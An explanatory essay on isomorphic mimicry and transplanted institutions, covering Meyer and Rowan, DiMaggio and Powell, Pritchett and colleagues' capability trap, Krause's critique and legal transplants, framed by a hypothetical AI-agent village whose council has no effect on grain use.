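# Isomorphic Mimicry, Transplanted Institutions and AI Agents That Copy Human Institutions

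## Form and function in institutions

Isomorphic mimicry is copying the form of a successful institution in a way that preserves legitimacy and hides a lack of function. The development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews apply the term to governments, but the ideas behind it come from biology and the sociology of organisations. Groups of AI programs now write constitutions and hold votes that resemble human ones, which raises a similar question about whether these institutions work as well as look like the originals.

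In a hypothetical simulated village, twelve AI agents share a grain store. They elect a council of three, which meets weekly, debates in the language of a town hall, keeps minutes and votes to limit each household to two sacks. However, the software that releases the grain is not connected to the council's votes, and no agent reads the minutes before drawing its share. Households continue to take three sacks, as they did before the election. Someone who read only the minutes would conclude that the village governs its grain, even though the store's log would show no effect from the council.

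### Institution, form and function

An institution is a set of rules, roles and shared expectations that shapes how members of a group behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes the term as unclear in ordinary speech and in philosophy. It finds that sociologists use the term somewhat more consistently, for complex social forms that reproduce themselves, such as governments, families, languages, hospitals and legal systems. An institution can also be much smaller than an organisation. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) counts the social status of doctor as an institution, and even a No Smoking sign.

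Form is what an institution looks like, including its offices, documents, titles, procedures and vocabulary. Function is the difference it makes to behaviour and outcomes. In the village, the election and the minutes belong to the form, and a fall in the amount of grain taken would have been the function. Many institutions perform their function through their form. For example, a signature on a contract is a formality that changes what a court will do.

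Philosophers of biology use the word "function" in two ways, and the difference matters for institutions too. On the causal-role account, which Robert Cummins developed in the 1970s and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* discusses, a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the larger system. On the selected-effects account, which *Teleological Explanation* sets out following Karen Neander, a trait's proper function is the effect for which it was selected. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound. The sound has a causal role in a medical examination, because doctors listen for it, but it is not the heart's proper function, because hearts were not selected for making it.

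People select institutions by keeping some and abolishing others, and their reason for keeping one can differ from its present effects. A government may keep an audit office because foreign lenders insist on one, regardless of what the office finds. Defining function as the difference an institution makes to behaviour and outcomes follows the causal-role account. An experimenter can test for function in this sense by changing the institution and observing what happens now. Identifying a function under the selected-effects account requires knowing the institution's history, but this account explains how an institution can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Similarly, the village council that rations nothing still has the function of rationing grain, in the sense that the agents set it up for that. Copying complicates the history further,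 because people kept the original institution for what it did in its own setting, while a copy may exist only because the original had a good reputation.

In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) complained that sociologists kept confusing people's motives for a practice with its consequences. He defined manifest functions as consequences that help a person or group to adjust or adapt, and that the participants intended. Latent functions also help in this way, but the participants neither intend nor recognise them. Merton's best-known example is the Hopi ceremony for rain. Meteorologists agree that the ceremony doesn't produce rain, but it brings scattered members of the group together and may strengthen their common identity. In Merton's view, an observer who overlooks these effects and just calls the ceremony superstition has substituted name-calling for analysis.

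He found the same oversight in industrial research. Investigators at the Western Electric company spent about two and a half years studying whether brighter or dimmer lighting changed workers' output. Output rose both in the groups whose lighting they altered and in the control group. They only later examined how taking part in an experiment had affected the workers' view of themselves and their relations with one another. Taking part in a procedure can evidently affect people regardless of the procedure's content. Similarly, the village council might make the agents more courteous in their other dealings even if it saves no grain.

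Merton's distinction between manifest and latent functions helps guard against calling an institution empty too soon. Used loosely, it also makes the charge impossible to prove, because a determined observer can find some latent function for almost anything. Observers can avoid this problem by naming the function before they look for it. For example, evidence can settle whether a council reduces the amount of grain taken, but it can hardly settle whether the council does nothing at all.

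### Mimicry in biology

In 1862 the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates described palatable Amazonian butterflies that closely resembled distasteful ones. This is now called Batesian mimicry, and it involves a mimic, a model and a deceived observer, known as the dupe. A hoverfly, for example, has no sting but looks like a wasp, so birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave it alone.

Some details of biological mimicry also apply to institutions. Natural selection improves a mimic only until the resemblance is good enough to keep predators away, so the closeness of the resemblance depends on how well predators can tell the mimic from its model. Birds hunt by sight, so the hoverfly's resemblance to the wasp is visual. Similarly, an inspector who reads only documents will tend to get good documents. The stripes also protect less as harmless mimics become more common relative to the stinging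 model, because more young birds first encounter a striped insect that does them no harm.

Resemblance alone does not establish deception. In Müllerian mimicry, several harmful species share the same warning colours, and the warning is accurate. Similarly, two courts can look alike because both work. A mimic's form can also be useful to the mimic. The hoverfly's stripes deter birds even though it has no sting, and a hollow institution may likewise benefit whoever maintains it. The analogy does not extend to intention, because a hoverfly has no beliefs about its stripes, whereas the founders of a hollow agency may sincerely expect it to work.

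"Isomorphic" comes from mathematics, where an isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence between two structures that preserves the relations among their parts. Sociologists borrowed the word for organisations that come to share a structure with one another or with the rules of the society around them. In his lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) credits his former Yale colleague Rosabeth Kanter with first using the word in print in the sense he and Paul DiMaggio later made standard.

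### Formal structure as myth and ceremony

Organisation theorists after Max Weber mostly explained formal structure, meaning the chart of offices and departments and the policies that link them, as the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan began from research showing that in many organisations people break the rules, decisions go unimplemented, and evaluation is too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure often fails to control the work, its spread needs another explanation.

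"Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony" (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) traces formal structure to the beliefs that modern societies hold about what a proper organisation contains. The paper calls these beliefs rationalised myths. They are rationalised because they present a social purpose as a technical matter with a correct procedure, and they are myths because people take them for granted without checking the results. Such a myth may well be true. Examples include personnel departments, accounting methods and research units, which are "littered around the societal landscape", so a founder needs little energy to assemble them. An organisation that includes the expected parts gains legitimacy, which is general acceptance that it is proper and deserves support. Legitimacy brings loans, staff and some protection from blame. Even if nobody reads, understands or believes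 a firm's econometric forecasts, they reassure investors, and managers can use them to show that they acted prudently if the plan fails. No Smoking signs protect an organisation from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them.

Conformity causes problems because general rules suit particular cases poorly and rules from different parts of society contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan write that an organisation can refuse ceremonial requirements, cut itself off from outsiders, admit cynically that its structure does not match its work, or promise reform. Each response helps only in part; a promise of reform, for instance, concedes that the present structure is illegitimate. The more durable solution is decoupling, which separates an organisation's formal rules from its daily work. Managers delegate to professionals and stop inspecting their work closely. Goals become vague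 (hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, "treat, not cure, patients"), and data on results disappear.

Decoupling survives only where inspection is light, and Meyer and Rowan predict that decoupled organisations will try to minimise inspection by both insiders and outsiders. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because this is more stable than relying on inspection. The scope for decoupling also depends on how easily people can judge the product. A car manufacturer has less scope than a school, because customers can inspect each car and sue over a bad one, while a high school graduate is harder to discredit through legal action.

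Meyer and Rowan observe that people committed to the official structure also coordinate informally to keep the work going, so their argument is not an accusation of fraud. They take no position on whether loosely coupled organisations serve society worse overall. They offer a theory with illustrations and suggest experiments, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections, but report no results from them.

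### Three pressures towards similarity

DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), asked how organisations in the same field come to look alike. They argued that, paradoxically, once a field has taken shape, rational people make their organisations more similar as they try to change them. They distinguished coercive, mimetic and normative pressures towards similarity.

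Coercive pressure comes from a body that an organisation depends on, such as the state or a large customer. One example is WNET, a public television station in New York. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts that the Reagan administration had slashed the government funding the station relied on, and that WNET was under pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

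Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty. When nobody knows what works, copying a successful or prestigious peer seems safe. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, cite Still and Strang's study of an elite bank that compared its practices with those of other firms. The bank chose to imitate highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. Normative pressure works through ideas of proper conduct, especially those that professionals learn in training and carry from one employer to the next. Boxenbaum and Jonsson's examples include large American firms adopting new accounting standards.

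Users of the theory often forget its limits. Powell restates it as a conditional claim. Organisations in the same niche grow alike through competition alone when it is fierce and selection depends on performance. Without such competition, they may still grow alike if they belong to a well-structured field and also face common regulation, ambiguous or unpredictable success, or strong professions. Powell concedes that the original article left open what happens when these pressures conflict.

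The evidence for how well the theory fits the facts is mixed. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that decades of research have not settled the question, partly because researchers measure similarity in different ways. One team studying British public organisations found a high degree of isomorphism when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. The programmes American colleges offered became less alike over time. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objects that this line of research is one-sided because it neglects how institutions diverge.

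A copied form can also be an early stage of a working institution. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe research by Edelman on American equal employment laws, which led organisations to change their formal structure first and their practice afterwards. An observer who looks only once, shortly after adoption, therefore cannot distinguish this case from a lasting decoupling of form from practice.

### Language model agents and agent societies

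A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. A language model agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions, uses tools and often keeps a memory. In each cycle, the program gives the model a description of the current situation, the model replies with an action such as "send this message" or "take two sacks", and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the next description. The memory is often just a file of notes that the program feeds back to the model. An agent society consists of many language model agents that interact repeatedly in a shared environment, and some have produced their own laws, markets and religions.

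Much of an institution's form in a society of AI agents is text, which language models produce quickly and easily. Its function depends on what happens to that text. Software may enforce a decision, for example by locking the grain store, or other agents may read the decision and behave differently. Neither happened with the village council's decisions.

### The four parts of a case of copying

Any case of copying has a template, a copier, an audience and an environment. The template is the existing institution, or a description of it, that supplies the form. The copier is the person, organisation or group of agents that adopts the form. The audience is those whose approval, money or restraint depends on the resemblance. The environment is everything else that determines whether the copy can work, including resources, enforcement and the habits of the people or agents it is meant to govern.

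| Part | Hoverfly | Firm with unread forecasts | Village council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Wasp | Companies that plan with professional economists | Human councils, as texts describe them |
| Copier | Hoverfly | The firm | The twelve agents |
| Audience | Insect-eating birds | Investors and customers | Anyone who reads the minutes |
| Environment | A habitat where wasps are common | The market in which the plan must succeed | The grain store and its software |

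One party can fill two of the roles of model, mimic and dupe. Some orchids attract male bees by resembling females of the same species, so that species is both model and dupe. A funder that rewards organisations for adopting its own procedures is likewise both model and audience. An organisation that copies others can also be its own audience, as when its members take its ceremonies as proof that it works. Outside inspection may change little in that case, because the people who run the organisation are the ones the copy has persuaded.

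## Isomorphic mimicry and the capability trap

Hollow public organisations can last for decades, although they cost money and disappoint the people who depend on them. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) tries to explain how. In many poor countries, state capability, a government's ability to carry out its own policies, has barely grown since independence, despite constant reform and billions of dollars in aid. The paper calls this stagnation a capability trap. It leaves aside the deep political and economic causes of failure and describes two techniques, isomorphic mimicry and premature load bearing, that allow a government to keep failing while it appears to reform.

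### Agents, organisations and the system

The explanation works on three levels. Agents are people, such as nurses, police officers and their managers. They work inside organisations, such as ministries, charities or firms. The system is the wider political and administrative setting, including whoever funds the organisations and judges their work.

An organisation needs legitimacy to keep its budget. According to Pritchett and colleagues, legitimacy comes mainly from two sources. One is demonstrated accomplishment. For example, a vaccination service earns trust when children in the district stop catching measles. The other is resemblance to a model with a good reputation elsewhere. A ministry can defend an untested programme by saying that international experts call it best practice. Most organisations presumably rely on some of each, and the system they work in determines which brings more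 legitimacy.

It does so partly by allowing or excluding novelty, meaning new organisations and new ways of working. It also matters whether the people with money and authority judge a novelty by how well it works or only by whether it fits their existing agenda. Competitive markets tend to be open to novelty and to let buyers judge it by use. Pritchett and colleagues borrow the example of the personal computer, which engineers at the best computer firms of the 1980s dismissed as a toy for hobbyists. It was inferior to the mainframe, but it did what most buyers needed, and those firms lost out. If the engineering profession had made the choice, the personal computer might never have emerged.

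Public services rarely face competition. A country has one police force, for example, and does not want a rival one. If nobody measures whether crime falls or pupils learn, the people who pay for these services cannot tell when they improve.

Suppose the head of a district health office has money for one project. She could try to make nurses come to work every day, which would mean years of quarrels with staff and might fail. Nobody counts attendance, so success would bring her little credit. Or she could adopt the staffing manual of an admired health service abroad. That would take a few months, an auditor could confirm it in an afternoon, and if patients fared no better, she could still say she had followed best practice. An honest and able official might well choose the manual. In such a system, mimicry can be an organisation's best strategy, and replacing its head with a better person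 may change very little.

The organisation's choice then affects everyone inside it. Managers who cannot show results have little reason to reward them, and staff whose results go unnoticed have little reason to do more than the rules require. The framework's two extremes look like this:

| Level | System closed to novelty, judging by conformity | System open to novelty, judging by results |
|---|---|---|
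| Organisation | Seeks legitimacy through resemblance | Seeks legitimacy through demonstrated success |
| Managers | Use resources for private or political advantage | Use resources to create value for the public |
| Front-line staff | Follow the rules at best, or do not perform | Adapt their work to each case |

In Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, organisations protect themselves from inspection. Pritchett and colleagues go further and argue that outsiders pay for the wrong thing. They blame development agencies in particular, because an agency can easily report the money it spent, the training sessions it held and the reforms a government adopted, all of which may leave performance unchanged.

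*Looking Like a State* implies that governments in need of foreign money will prefer promises they can keep on paper. *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, a study of World Bank environment and natural resource projects, found roughly that. Countries that depended heavily on aid were more likely to choose targets about how public institutions are organised than targets about what policies achieve. Their choice of targets reflects the incentive, although a project with purely organisational targets might still build something useful.

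Pritchett and colleagues accept some copying. They think every country should have an effective cheap vaccine, and that there are a limited number of ways to stop hyperinflation. They object to copying in services that require large numbers of staff to use judgement face to face, such as teaching, policing and settling disputes. They also think that institutions of different forms can perform well. The Dutch state mostly pays for pupils to attend schools of their choice instead of running a large central school service, yet Dutch pupils score at or slightly above the average for rich countries.

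### Rural schools in India and a courthouse in the Solomon Islands

In 1996 the economist Jean Drèze led a survey of government schools in several Indian states, which found 48 percent of rural teachers absent, according to Pritchett and colleagues. In 2001 the Indian government launched Sarva Shiksha Abhiyan, a national programme that paid for school buildings, more teachers, teacher training and new teaching methods. When researchers later repeated the survey, enrolment had risen and many schools had better buildings, but teacher absence was again 48 percent, a figure that Pritchett and colleagues describe as very preliminary. A separate nationwide exercise found no systematic gain in children's basic reading and mathematics.

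The 48 percent figure should be read cautiously, because Frontline's *Report card* (2009), an account of the original survey and its 2006 repeat, gives a different measure. In both years, about half of the government schools had no teaching going on when the investigators arrived. Teachers were sometimes present but not teaching. At one school, the head was on leave and three of the remaining five teachers stood chatting in the playground while children wandered about.

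National surveys put absence itself much lower. *Teacher absence in India* found 25 percent of government primary teachers absent during unannounced visits. State rates ranged from 15 percent in Maharashtra to 42 percent in Jharkhand, so even the highest was below 48 percent. Muralidharan, Das and colleagues (2014), in *The Fiscal Cost of Weak Governance*, followed schools in 1,297 villages across the country. Large investments had substantially improved buildings, pupil-teacher ratios and monitoring, but 23.6 percent of teachers were still absent. The broader data support the pattern Pritchett and colleagues describe, but with absence at about half the level they give.

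The reform did achieve some things, whatever happened in the classroom. According to Frontline, the share of six- to twelve-year-olds who were out of school fell from 20 percent to about 5 percent between the two surveys. By 2006 most schools regularly served a cooked midday meal, and almost all handed out free textbooks.

The school committees fit the idea of mimicry better. The reform set up committees of parents and local leaders to hold teachers to account, and 96 percent of schools had one. But the most powerful members were usually the village head and the head teacher, who themselves needed supervision. Some members did not know they belonged to a committee. In one village in Uttar Pradesh, members told researchers that they signed registers for meetings that had never taken place.

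The conventional school system that failed elsewhere in northern India could evidently work in a different environment. Neighbouring Himachal Pradesh ran the same kind of system, with government schools and mostly permanent teachers, but 92 percent of enrolled children were in school on the day of the visit, against 66 percent in the other states, and far fewer schools were idle. Frontline attributes the difference to responsible management and a relatively equal society.

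The second case comes from the Solomon Islands, which suffered a period of violence in the early 2000s. Pritchett and colleagues describe a large international mission to restore security and justice. Its showpieces were a modern jail and a modern courthouse, each costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year, and the jail held a handful of inmates. Meanwhile, a backlog of 800 cases kept growing, magistrates seldom visited, and officials were paid only when there was money.

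A donor can finish a building, photograph it and count it as a result, but a magistrate's salary must be funded every year, with no opening ceremony to mark it. The backlog shows that function was missing, because people were waiting for a service the new buildings did not provide. Without the backlog, the evidence would be weaker, since one year is a short trial for a courthouse and a nearly empty jail could in principle be good news. Pritchett and colleagues chose both cases from their own experience to illustrate the theory, so neither can show how common such failures are.

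### Premature load bearing

Premature load bearing occurs when reformers give a new organisation more demanding tasks than it can yet handle, and it fails. The organisation is like a concrete floor poured yesterday, which can look the same as one poured last year but will crack if someone parks a lorry on it.

In *Capability Traps?*, a 2010 working paper, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews traced the mistake to wishful thinking about how fast a government can improve. They argued that excessive demands can weaken an administration or even make it collapse. In the 2012 paper they added that unrealistic expectations cut short local learning and deprive reform of legitimacy and political support. After several anti-corruption agencies have failed, for example, people are unlikely to put much effort into another.

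Customs duties show how the demands on an organisation can exceed its capability. In Kenya and Pakistan, the duty collected as a share of import value rose with the official rate until that rate reached about 60 percent. Raising the official rate further brought in no more. A higher duty gives importers more reason to offer bribes and customs officers more reason to accept them. Officers who could enforce a moderate tariff tolerably well could hardly enforce a steep one, so a rate increase that looked likely to raise revenue only widened the gap between law and practice.

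Surveyors began mapping land ownership in Afghanistan in 1966 with heavy American support. By 1977 they had covered about 45 percent of landowners and a fifth of the arable land, at enormous cost, but the government had issued no title deeds. The revolution then ended the work. A later national development strategy nevertheless set a target of starting to register titles in every urban and rural area by the end of 2008. Registering land means resolving rival claims across a whole country, which is hard even for an established administration.

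Mimicry makes this kind of overloading more likely. A ministry with the organisation chart of a Danish ministry appears ready to do the same work. Its officials can hardly object without admitting that the chart is misleading, and admitting this may put their funding at risk.

The concept's weakness is that it is easy to apply after the fact. One can always explain an organisation's failure by saying the load was too heavy, and its success by saying the load was about right. To test the claim, researchers would have to estimate an organisation's capacity before it receives the task. The customs data come close to this, since they show the same kind of organisation under different loads.

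### Responses to failure

Pritchett and colleagues argue that the usual responses to repeated failure each look sensible on their own but keep the arrangement going.

A government may conclude that the policy was wrong and adopt a better one, but the new policy will also fail if it demands as much of the staff as the old one, and several years will pass before anyone can be sure. Or the government may conclude that staff lack skills, which is nearly always partly true, and send them on courses. But a trained nurse may work much as she did before if her workload is still impossible or if still nobody cares whether she turns up.

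Foreign agencies often protect their own projects by building a separate channel around the weak ministry, with its own staff, accounts and vehicles. Pritchett and colleagues call this cocooning. The project may succeed, but it uses so much money and scarce talent that the ministry could never run the whole service in the same way. A country can therefore have many successful projects in a sector that never improves. The remaining response is to spend more, because a shortage of money seems the only explanation left for failure when the goal is good, the policy has worked in Denmark and the organisation looks like its Danish counterpart.

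More promising responses tend to be unattractive. A government could limit its ambitions to what its staff can already do, but this looks like accepting second best and can sound insulting when a foreign adviser suggests it. It could choose sturdy, old-fashioned methods over advanced ones, but few people admire this. It could confront the organisation directly, but by then politicians and officials may be profiting from the way it works, and few people with power want it to change.

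### How long would it take to reach Singapore's level?

To show how slow progress has been, Pritchett and colleagues calculated how many years weak states would need to catch up with Singapore. They rescaled 2008 ratings of government performance so that Somalia, the lowest, scored 1 and Singapore scored 10.

Myanmar scored 2.5 on the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness about sixty years after it became independent in 1948. If it started from the bottom of the scale, at 1, it gained 1.5 points in that time, or 0.025 points a year. It was still 7.5 points behind Singapore, and at that rate it would take another 300 years to reach Singapore's score.

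In general, a country with score *s* that has been independent for *A* years needs

*T* = *A* × (10 − *s*) / (*s* − 1)

years to reach Singapore's level at its past average pace. The researchers applied the method to three different ratings and averaged the results. For the fifteen weakest countries the average was 672 years, and for the next fifteen it was 209.

The assumed starting point is too low for some countries, which must have had a working administration at independence. They have gained less than the method assumes, or nothing at all, so the calculation gives an upper limit on the countries' average pace so far. This limit is fairly robust as a statement about the past, because a state still near the bottom of the scale after sixty years cannot have climbed quickly for long without also falling back.

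The number of years is much less robust, because a small change in a low score makes a large difference. The three ratings give 302, 750 and 500 years for Myanmar, which the formula converts back to scores of about 2.5, 1.7 and 2.0. A disagreement of less than one point on a ten-point scale therefore adds more than four centuries. The average for the weakest group also varies widely, with 325 years on one rating and 1,204 on another. A country very close to the bottom can dominate this average, as Haiti's result on one rating is 4,080 years.

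The estimate also depends strangely on the date of independence. A country with Myanmar's score and 180 years of independence would need 900 years by this method, although its administration works no worse today than Myanmar's.

Pritchett and colleagues also extrapolated from countries' pace of change since 1985 where they had data over time. Myanmar would match Singapore's quality of bureaucracy in 72 years but would never match its control of corruption, because Myanmar's corruption score had been getting worse. They later repeated the exercise for 102 developing countries, using data up to 2012 and a target well below Singapore's level. Of the 49 countries with weak or very weak capability, 36 had declined since 1996. Uganda had improved, but so slowly that it would need about 6,000 years to reach the target.

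These numbers are not forecasts, as the researchers themselves say. A straight-line projection cannot account for a war, a good government or a sudden run of reforms. Singapore rose far faster than the weak states in the table, so slow growth is not inevitable. The projection also doesn't show why growth is slow. Sixty years of stagnation could result from mimicry, but also from poverty, civil war or rulers who prefer a weak state, so the claim that copying contributes to the trap needs other evidence.

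### Krause's three kinds of copying

The most developed reply came from the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank. Krause (2012), in *Development*, agreed that donors deserved the criticism but denied that this made copying bad for the governments that do it. In a longer 2013 note, Krause distinguished three kinds of copying.

In adaptation through mimicry, a government copies something that seems to work elsewhere and then changes it until it works at home. Japan did this in the late nineteenth century with its postal system, police and army. Krause adds more recent examples from public budgeting. Sweden's budget reforms of the 1990s had deep roots in its own fiscal history, but Swedish officials also studied an academic index that ranked European countries by their formal budget rules, and they disliked being placed near Italy. Chile drew on international ideas about performance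 management when it reformed a budget process that already worked well. Mexico later learned from Chile.

Krause defends such copying because people seldom know why an institution works. A government that waited for a full explanation would wait a long time, so it may reasonably start by copying a good performer. Carrying out the reform is harder. A consultant can design a single treasury account to hold all of a government's money, but someone still has to overcome the ministries that want to keep their own accounts and staff treasury offices outside the capital.

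Insincere mimicry is copying to satisfy a donor. Around 2000, poor countries that wanted debt relief or cheap loans had to write a Poverty Reduction Strategy Paper, a national plan based on consultation and monitored to international standards. The model suited Uganda, whose experience had inspired much of it, but was very unlikely to suit every other country that had to follow it. Krause compares the result to what happens whenever an authority attaches money to a target, which is that people meet the target in the easiest way. A government wants to survive, and writing a plan is easier than raising taxes. In his view, this is a problem for the donor, who pays for reforms and gets only a written plan, but not obviously for the government.

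Krause calls the third kind institutional ventriloquism. It occurs in states so fragmented that the central government cannot form plans and carry them out. Foreign advisers propose reforms, foreign donors pay for them, and foreign consultants write the documents and do much of the work, but the reforms look like the state's own. Krause thinks this does harm because each government unit attaches itself to whichever donor will fund it, which fragments the state further and keeps it from developing the ability to adapt on its own.

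His evidence includes a study of eight countries recovering from conflict. Seven tried to introduce medium-term expenditure frameworks, which plan government spending several years ahead, but only one succeeded. In many cases officials were still struggling to produce a credible budget for a single year.

Krause's distinction improves the theory because it shifts attention from whether a government copied to whether it could change what it copied. His first kind is not isomorphic mimicry as defined here, because it ends in a working institution. But Krause admits that nobody knows exactly what separates successful copiers from the rest, so his categories are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance.

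Krause's defence of insincere copying is less convincing. Pritchett and colleagues already accept that mimicry can be the best strategy for an organisation, but they object to its effect on everyone else. Officials who spend months on a plan for donors cannot spend those months on the budget. Krause cites earlier work, which he co-edited, showing that the strategy papers often fitted badly with existing government structures and that both suffered. In a weak state, insincere copying may also turn into ventriloquism, as people paid by the donor take over more of the work.

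In ventriloquism, the government looks like the copier, but the outside agency selects the template, has its consultants make the copy and then, as the audience, judges whether it is good enough.

### Tests and criticism of the mimicry thesis

In *Isomorphism and the Limits to African Public Financial Management Reform*, Andrews, one of the three researchers behind the thesis, tested it on budget reforms in 31 African countries. His statistical analysis found some support for the explanation that governments reform more for legitimacy than for efficiency. Krause notes how similar the reforms were. Most of the 31 governments pursued multi-year frameworks, performance budgeting and top-down budgeting, often all at once. Rich countries differ considerably in these practices, so 31 separate studies of local needs probably would not have recommended the same package.

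Uniform reforms are good evidence of copying but weaker evidence that the copies exist only in form, since practice may still change to match, as it did after the American equal employment laws.

Research on the civil service is consistent with Andrews's. *Differential impacts in managerial civil service reform* describes qualitative studies and evaluations by aid organisations suggesting that managerial reforms in developing countries have often failed because governments adopted the formal rules without putting them into practice. It also discusses a concern, raised by Allen Schick in 1998, that such reforms may increase the abuse of office where officials lack a public service ethos and nobody punishes corruption.

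Country comparisons reveal little about how individual officials come to make such choices. *On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices* (Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2018) used experimental and qualitative data from public employees to investigate how pressures towards similarity may lead to poor decisions. Such experiments matter because the thesis assumes that officials respond to what the system rewards, yet most of its evidence concerns whole governments.

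Terence Wood, a researcher on aid, raised a broader objection in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011). He admired the 2010 paper but thought its governance ratings were too pessimistic. Health and education had improved in most of the least developed countries while their ratings stayed the same. Perhaps imitation ministries govern well enough to allow some progress, in which case abolishing them would do harm. Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge in the 2012 paper that life expectancy, schooling and incomes have risen at unprecedented rates for many poor people, but they treat state capability as a separate matter. Their position is consistent, but if function means the difference an institution makes to outcomes, falling child mortality is some evidence that these institutions function, unless cheap vaccines and rising incomes would have reduced it anyway.

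Wood also doubted that better incentives would be enough. Pritchett and colleagues had some hope for aid that pays for results, assuming that governments could deliver results if rewarded. Wood thought that leaders in the worst-governed countries often lack the power to improve services, whatever the reward, so such aid would punish the neediest.

He recommended studying why some departments work much better than others within the same country, which is hard to explain by the national system. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 and holds free elections for hundreds of millions of voters, but about a quarter of its rural government teachers were missing from school on a given day. Part of the reason may be the kind of work each department does. People who care about a launch or an election quickly notice when it fails or is miscounted, but an idle classroom in a remote village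 can go unnoticed for years.

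## Why transplanted institutions often fail

A copied institution can fail even when everyone involved wants it to work. Its founders may study the original, fund the copy properly and enforce its rules, yet achieve little because the original relied on conditions they lack. Such a copy has poor fit, meaning it does not suit the resources, habits and other institutions around it.

One example is the limited liability company, which lets people invest in a business without risking more than the money they put in, so a firm can raise capital from strangers. When China introduced this kind of company in the early twentieth century, many firms took the name but remained unincorporated family businesses. They had little need for the new form because they already raised most of their money from relatives, and kinship ensured that people met their obligations.

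Poor fit can look like isomorphic mimicry from outside, since both leave official documents that have little effect, but the remedies differ. A ministry that copies to please donors may change when donors reward something else. Donor rewards would not have made a Chinese family firm need outside shareholders.

### Law in forty-nine countries

A transplant is a law or institution that developed in one society and was moved to another. Most countries' legal systems are transplants, largely because European states spread their own through conquest and settlement in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

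In the 1990s the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compared laws that protect investors in 49 countries. Written protection was strongest in countries with English common law and weakest in countries with French or German civil law. Some readers inferred that poor countries should import English law. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001, journal version 2003), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard used the same countries to test whether the way a country received its law mattered more than where the law came from.

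One explanation is that a law works only if people use it, and people use it only if they understand it and see some benefit. Even a rule as simple as "do not steal" doesn't settle whether a herder who overgrazes common land is a thief. Judges who received the rule from abroad may lack the rough shared sense of the answer that judges who grew up with it have. If their rulings are then strange or unpredictable, people avoid the courts, and nobody demands better ones.

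Berkowitz and colleagues classed ten countries as origins, which had developed their legal order mainly at home: Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They divided the other 39 into 11 receptive and 28 unreceptive transplants. A receptive country had either adapted the foreign law to local conditions or had a population that already knew its basic principles. Australia, Canada and New Zealand counted as receptive because British settlers already knew the law they brought with them, and Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan because they had adapted the foreign law.

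Colombia was an unreceptive transplant. It copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, but dropped the requirement, still common in Europe, that the state approve new corporations. At the end of the nineteenth century it followed Chilean law and made approval compulsory, although most other countries had relaxed the rule by then. The legislative records give no reason for either change.

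To measure how well legal institutions worked, the researchers used five ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from 0 to 10. They combined these into one score, which they called legality:

Legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × safety from expropriation + 0.384 × safety from broken contracts

The weights came from principal components analysis, a statistical method used here to keep as much of the variation between countries as possible in a single score, which was 84.6 percent. A country with five perfect ratings would score about 21.9, and the average score was 16.05.

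Unreceptive transplants scored about 3.0 points lower than origins, a gap known as the transplant effect, after the researchers controlled for legal family and membership of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. French legal origin was associated with a further drop of about 2.1 points. Receptive transplants scored as well as origins, so importing law did no measurable harm in itself.

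The two groups of transplants had similar written laws. Their scores on indices of shareholder and creditor protection did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and the unreceptive countries had the higher average for creditor protection. However, the unreceptive countries had weaker courts and more corruption.

In this analysis, the way a country received its law affected income only indirectly, through legality. Each extra point of legality went with about 39 percent more income per person, so a deficit of three points corresponds to an income about 63 percent lower. Colombia's income per person was $1,400 in 1994. Berkowitz and colleagues estimated that it would have been roughly $3,785 if Colombia had been a receptive transplant.

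That estimate holds only if the equations describe cause and effect, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do. Legality and income per person have a correlation of 0.91. Good courts may raise incomes, but the correlation could also arise because rich countries can pay for better courts, or because people who rate courts are kinder to rich countries. The effect of unreceptive transplantation is also hard to separate from that of OECD membership, since 24 of the 28 unreceptive transplants were outside the OECD and 18 of the other 21 countries were in it. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that weak law may itself have kept some countries out of the OECD.

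The people classifying the countries also had to use judgement, and they knew how each country had turned out. Knowing this makes it easy to see careful adaptation in Japan and blind copying in Colombia. The researchers reclassified some disputed cases, including Mexico, Spain and the United States, and the main result held. But the effect of familiarity with the law is still difficult to separate from the effects of settlement. British migrants to Australia brought their law, but they also seized the land and took control of the economy, and any of this could have shaped later institutions.

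Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are exceptions. All four count as unreceptive, yet Singapore is the country Pritchett and colleagues used as their standard of good government. A bad start evidently does not prevent a country from building effective institutions later.

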